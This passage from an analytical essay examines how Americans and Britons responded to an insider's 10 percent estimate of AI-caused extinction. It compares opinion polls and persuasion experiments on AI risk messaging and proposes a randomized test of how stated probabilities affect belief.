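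Other pollsters asked different questions. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, reports that 38 percent of American adults were very concerned, and 35 percent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, which is a much broader fear than extinction.

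*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey taken before the posts. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, and 27 percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction.

These results range from 27 to 73 percent, but they don't necessarily conflict, because someone who believed Hubinger's figure exactly could be counted in two of the three groups below.

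| Poll | Answer | Share | Would someone who believes 10 percent say this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | Extinction from AI is likely | 27 percent | No |
| Public First | The risk is at least moderate | 63 percent | Probably |
| Quinnipiac | Very or somewhat concerned | 73 percent | Probably |

### How did people hear "10 percent"?

The Public First poll is the best evidence of how the public reacted, because it took place only days after the posts and offered several levels of risk. But it described those levels in words, and people disagree about which word fits 10 percent. Juster's scale for predicting purchases labels a 1 in 10 chance a "very slight possibility", but most people would probably call a 1 in 10 chance of dying from a flight or a medicine significant. So the 61 percent who chose small, moderate or significant could all have had roughly the same number in mind.

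If the 17 percent who answered "almost certain" meant that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, their probability was perhaps nine times Hubinger's. They may have held that view already, or remembered only that an insider expects disaster, as fuzzy-trace theory would predict. But they may have been almost certain only that AI *could* wipe everyone out, which is how Landymore describes them. A person can be sure of that while putting the chance at 10 percent. Some may have picked the strongest answer to show that they were alarmed.

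At the other end, 7 percent saw no risk. Some may have heard the 10 percent figure and rejected it, while others may never have heard it. Only someone who accepted the figure and still answered "none" would be treating a 10 percent chance as zero, and the poll doesn't show how many people did that. Still, if many people rounded 10 percent down to nothing, more than 7 percent should have answered "none."

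The answers also don't form two clusters the way the bids in McClelland's insurance experiment did. "Moderate" was the most popular answer. This is weak evidence against a split in how people respond to AI risk, because unsure respondents often choose a middle option, and rating a risk is different from paying to avoid it.

People's opinion of the speaker could matter as much as their understanding of the number. About half of Public First's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn about extinction believe what they say, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Distrust could lead some people to dismiss the 10 percent figure as advertising for a powerful product, and others to assume that a company would admit to only part of the danger.

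Political differences over the risk of extinction were modest. In the Public First poll, 70 percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 percent of Trump voters, and the two groups were equally likely to answer "almost certain". The gap was wider for AI's risks in general. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called those risks very serious in an Economist/YouGov poll from September 18 to 21. Misunderstanding of percentages could explain that difference only if it were much more common in one party.

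### Did opinion change in September?

A single poll can't show whether the posts changed anyone's mind, because that requires asking the same question shortly before and after them. The Argument's 27 percent and Public First's 63 percent aren't comparable, because the first figure counts people who think extinction is likely and the second includes people who see only a moderate risk.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34 percent expected more good than harm, little changed from when it asked the same question in March. This doesn't show that the posts had no effect on beliefs about extinction, because a person who learned in September that AI might end the world could still expect it to help with daily tasks such as writing emails.

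YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers a much longer period and reports on concern about extinction itself. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were concerned rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives. AI systems improved enormously in those three years, and the politics of AI changed too, so the increase among liberals can't be attributed to the posts. The lack of change among conservatives suggests that years of news about the same technology, including many expert forecasts, don't necessarily change everyone's views.

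In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes growing worry around the time of the warnings, but "the impact of AI" includes lost jobs and faked videos as well as extinction. The Argument could provide a better test by asking voters its June question again, although even a large increase might be due to Amodei's essay or something else that happened over the summer.

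### Concern, priority and action

Most Americans support restrictions on AI when a pollster proposes them. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. Given four options for the pace of development, 30 percent chose to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent chose to slow down.

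When Public First offered a starker choice, 48 percent said AI was good enough and developers should pause, while 31 percent wanted them to continue because of the benefits. The difference between 48 and 30 percent could simply reflect the options offered, since some people who would choose a pause over full speed probably prefer a slowdown to either. The CBS News poll also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

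Few of these questions mentioned a serious downside. Public First asked about one, and according to Sputnik, 43 percent of respondents would accept the United States falling behind other countries if that made AI safer, while 37 percent would accept the risks to stay ahead. That six-point margin is much narrower than the one for safety standards, and it might be narrower still if respondents were asked about higher taxes or delayed medicines.

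Support also doesn't mean people consider the issue urgent. In The Argument's poll, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. Jain reports that 25 percent thought humanity could go extinct because of AI but didn't rank AI that highly. They made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. That leaves only about 2 percent of all voters who both expected extinction and put AI in their top two, so most of the voters who considered AI a top issue probably had other reasons, such as jobs.

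That poll came before September, and more voters may rank AI highly now. But worries about work were still strong in October. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, said his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks.

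People who do fear a catastrophe may also have a different one in mind from the one Hubinger described. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Autonomous agents are the less controllable danger, which should make people dread them more, but human misuse is more familiar.

People may have taken the number seriously and still given AI a low priority. The typical American in Coleman's study said the chance of extinction would have to reach 30 percent before preventing it should come first. Someone with that threshold could believe the 10 percent figure, worry about it, support a safety law and still choose a candidate based on health care. AI also ranked low among feared causes of extinction to begin with. When Rethink Priorities, a research organization, polled 2,444 US adults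 in April 2023, only 4 percent named AI as the most likely cause, compared with 42 percent for nuclear war.

None of these polls recorded what people did. Reading a post or telling a pollster that AI needs guardrails takes only a few seconds. Data on whether more people wrote to their representatives, joined campaigns or changed their vote would be better evidence of how the public has reacted.

### Arguments about extinction

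Experiments can separate the effect of a message from that of everything else in the news. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal test by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave their estimate again.

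In the main round, with about 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percent. One of the eleven arguments was a control that discussed only how AI contributes to making music. It was third worst at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling. Participants' ratings of an argument are therefore a poor guide to whether it changed their minds.

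The appeal to expert opinion was the least effective argument at raising estimates. This is surprising, because campaigners often rely on it, and Hubinger's statement is itself an expert opinion. A commenter on the article suggested that the experts' figure reassured many participants. They read that experts give human extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", but their own median estimate had been 11 percent and their average 24 percent.

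If that is right, people treat a stated probability partly as evidence and move toward it. A figure of 1 percent would calm most of the participants, 10 percent would leave the typical one about where they were, and 20 percent would alarm them. But a few different answers could change the ranking, because splitting 500 people among eleven arguments leaves only about 45 for each, of whom about nine would raise their estimate and seven would lower it. People may also simply dislike being asked to defer to experts.

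People also gave substantially lower estimates when they chose from buttons, which included "<1%" and "1–5%", than when they typed a number or moved a slider. Nathan Young, who helped run the survey, suspects that the buttons made low answers seem more acceptable. Counterarguments mattered too. In an early round that listed them under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. A newspaper article that quotes a skeptic after Hubinger could have a similar effect.

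### Headlines and slogans

The largest experiments tested reactions to news headlines. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three online experiments between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about existential risk. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

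The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 6 to 7 percent of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10, the increase was 0.31 points and was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The question about capability asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm. A reader who learned that a future system might be able to kill everyone could therefore give a higher rating without thinking that this was more likely to happen. Hoes and Gilardi recognized that the question mixed several ideas, and in the later experiments they asked separately about likelihood within ten years and about impact.

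Participants in the third experiment thought existential risks were less likely than immediate ones. More surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about equally, although the immediate risks included misinformation and biased decisions and the existential risks included catastrophe. This may be partly because a 10-point scale leaves little room to rate anything much higher than a harm people already consider serious. But it also suggests many people don't feel how bad extinction would be. If so, their fear is probably too weak to make them neglect the probability.

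The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the 10-point scale. That drop didn't appear in the third experiment, which had more participants. So a person who hears the 10 percent figure will probably keep worrying about jobs too, as the AP-NORC results suggest.

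*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 messages about AI on six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs ranked first and children also did well. Existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

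This method ranks the messages but doesn't measure how much any of them persuades people. A slogan about extinction could persuade many readers and still rank below one about their children. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message could lower the theme's average, as happened with mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize the public and were looking for the themes that would do it best.

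The proposed explanations for the weak result for extinction are that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast technology can improve, and struggle to relate an unprecedented disaster to their own lives. The test didn't compare these explanations with the simpler one that people find extinction unlikely. Weapons of mass destruction, which could also kill enormous numbers of people, did moderately well. That fits the idea that people need a scene to picture, since many people have seen images of Hiroshima.

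The survey took place eleven months before Coxon resigned, when few people encountered the subject of extinction. A warning from inside an AI company may also be more persuasive than an anonymous slogan, so the same test would be worth running again.

### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience responded. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed surveys both before and after the event.

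Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies could proceed largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, with 29 people raising their answer, 6 lowering it, and 54 keeping it the same. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
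|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 percent | 0 percent | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39 percent | 10 percent | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 percent | 3 percent | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0 percent | 20 percent | −4 points |

The pattern makes sense because newcomers had more to learn, but there were only 15 of them, and the drop among experts comes from two people. There was also no control group. Some attendees may have given higher answers because they had just listened for an hour to a speaker who expects disaster, or because answering a question twice makes people reconsider. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The attendees were also unusual, since they chose to spend an evening on this subject and their median answer before the talk was between 40 and 60 percent.

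The answer options may have contributed to those high numbers. Attendees chose from seven ranges, five of which were above 20 percent. The lowest, "under 5%", was labeled "very unlikely or impossible", and the range from 5 to 20 percent was labeled "unlikely". On that scale, the event Hubinger warned about counts as unlikely. AI Impacts got lower answers when it offered people more low options, so the Harvard audience might also have given lower answers if the ranges had been different.

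### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have given randomly chosen groups different probabilities of extinction from AI, or the same probability in different formats, though a small or unpublished one may exist. The closest is the test of the AI Impacts argument that mentioned 5 percent, but no group read that argument with a different figure or without one. The Zurich experiments varied the kind of story, and the 2025 message test varied the theme.

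Every prediction about how people will react to 1, 10 or 20 percent is limited because the evidence comes from gambles, diseases, floods and side effects. In those cases, people mostly had no reason to doubt the stated number and often knew what it was a share of. Neither is true of the AI figures. Decision weights, ratio bias and the 1-in-X effect might all work as usual for people who accept the figure, but we might still learn little from them about a public that is deciding whether to believe it.

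The experiment would be easy to run. Six groups could each read one version of a warning in which the same expert puts the chance of extinction from AI within the next decade at 1, 10 or 20 percent, written as either a percentage or a 1-in-X ratio. A seventh would read the warning without a number. Everyone would then say how likely they think extinction is, how worried they are, and whether they would support a policy with a stated cost.

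The flat weighting curve for side effects predicts only a small difference between reactions to 10 and 20 percent, but researchers would usually detect it with 250 people in each group and the two formats combined. The experiment would need 1,750 people in total, fewer than Public First surveyed in three days.
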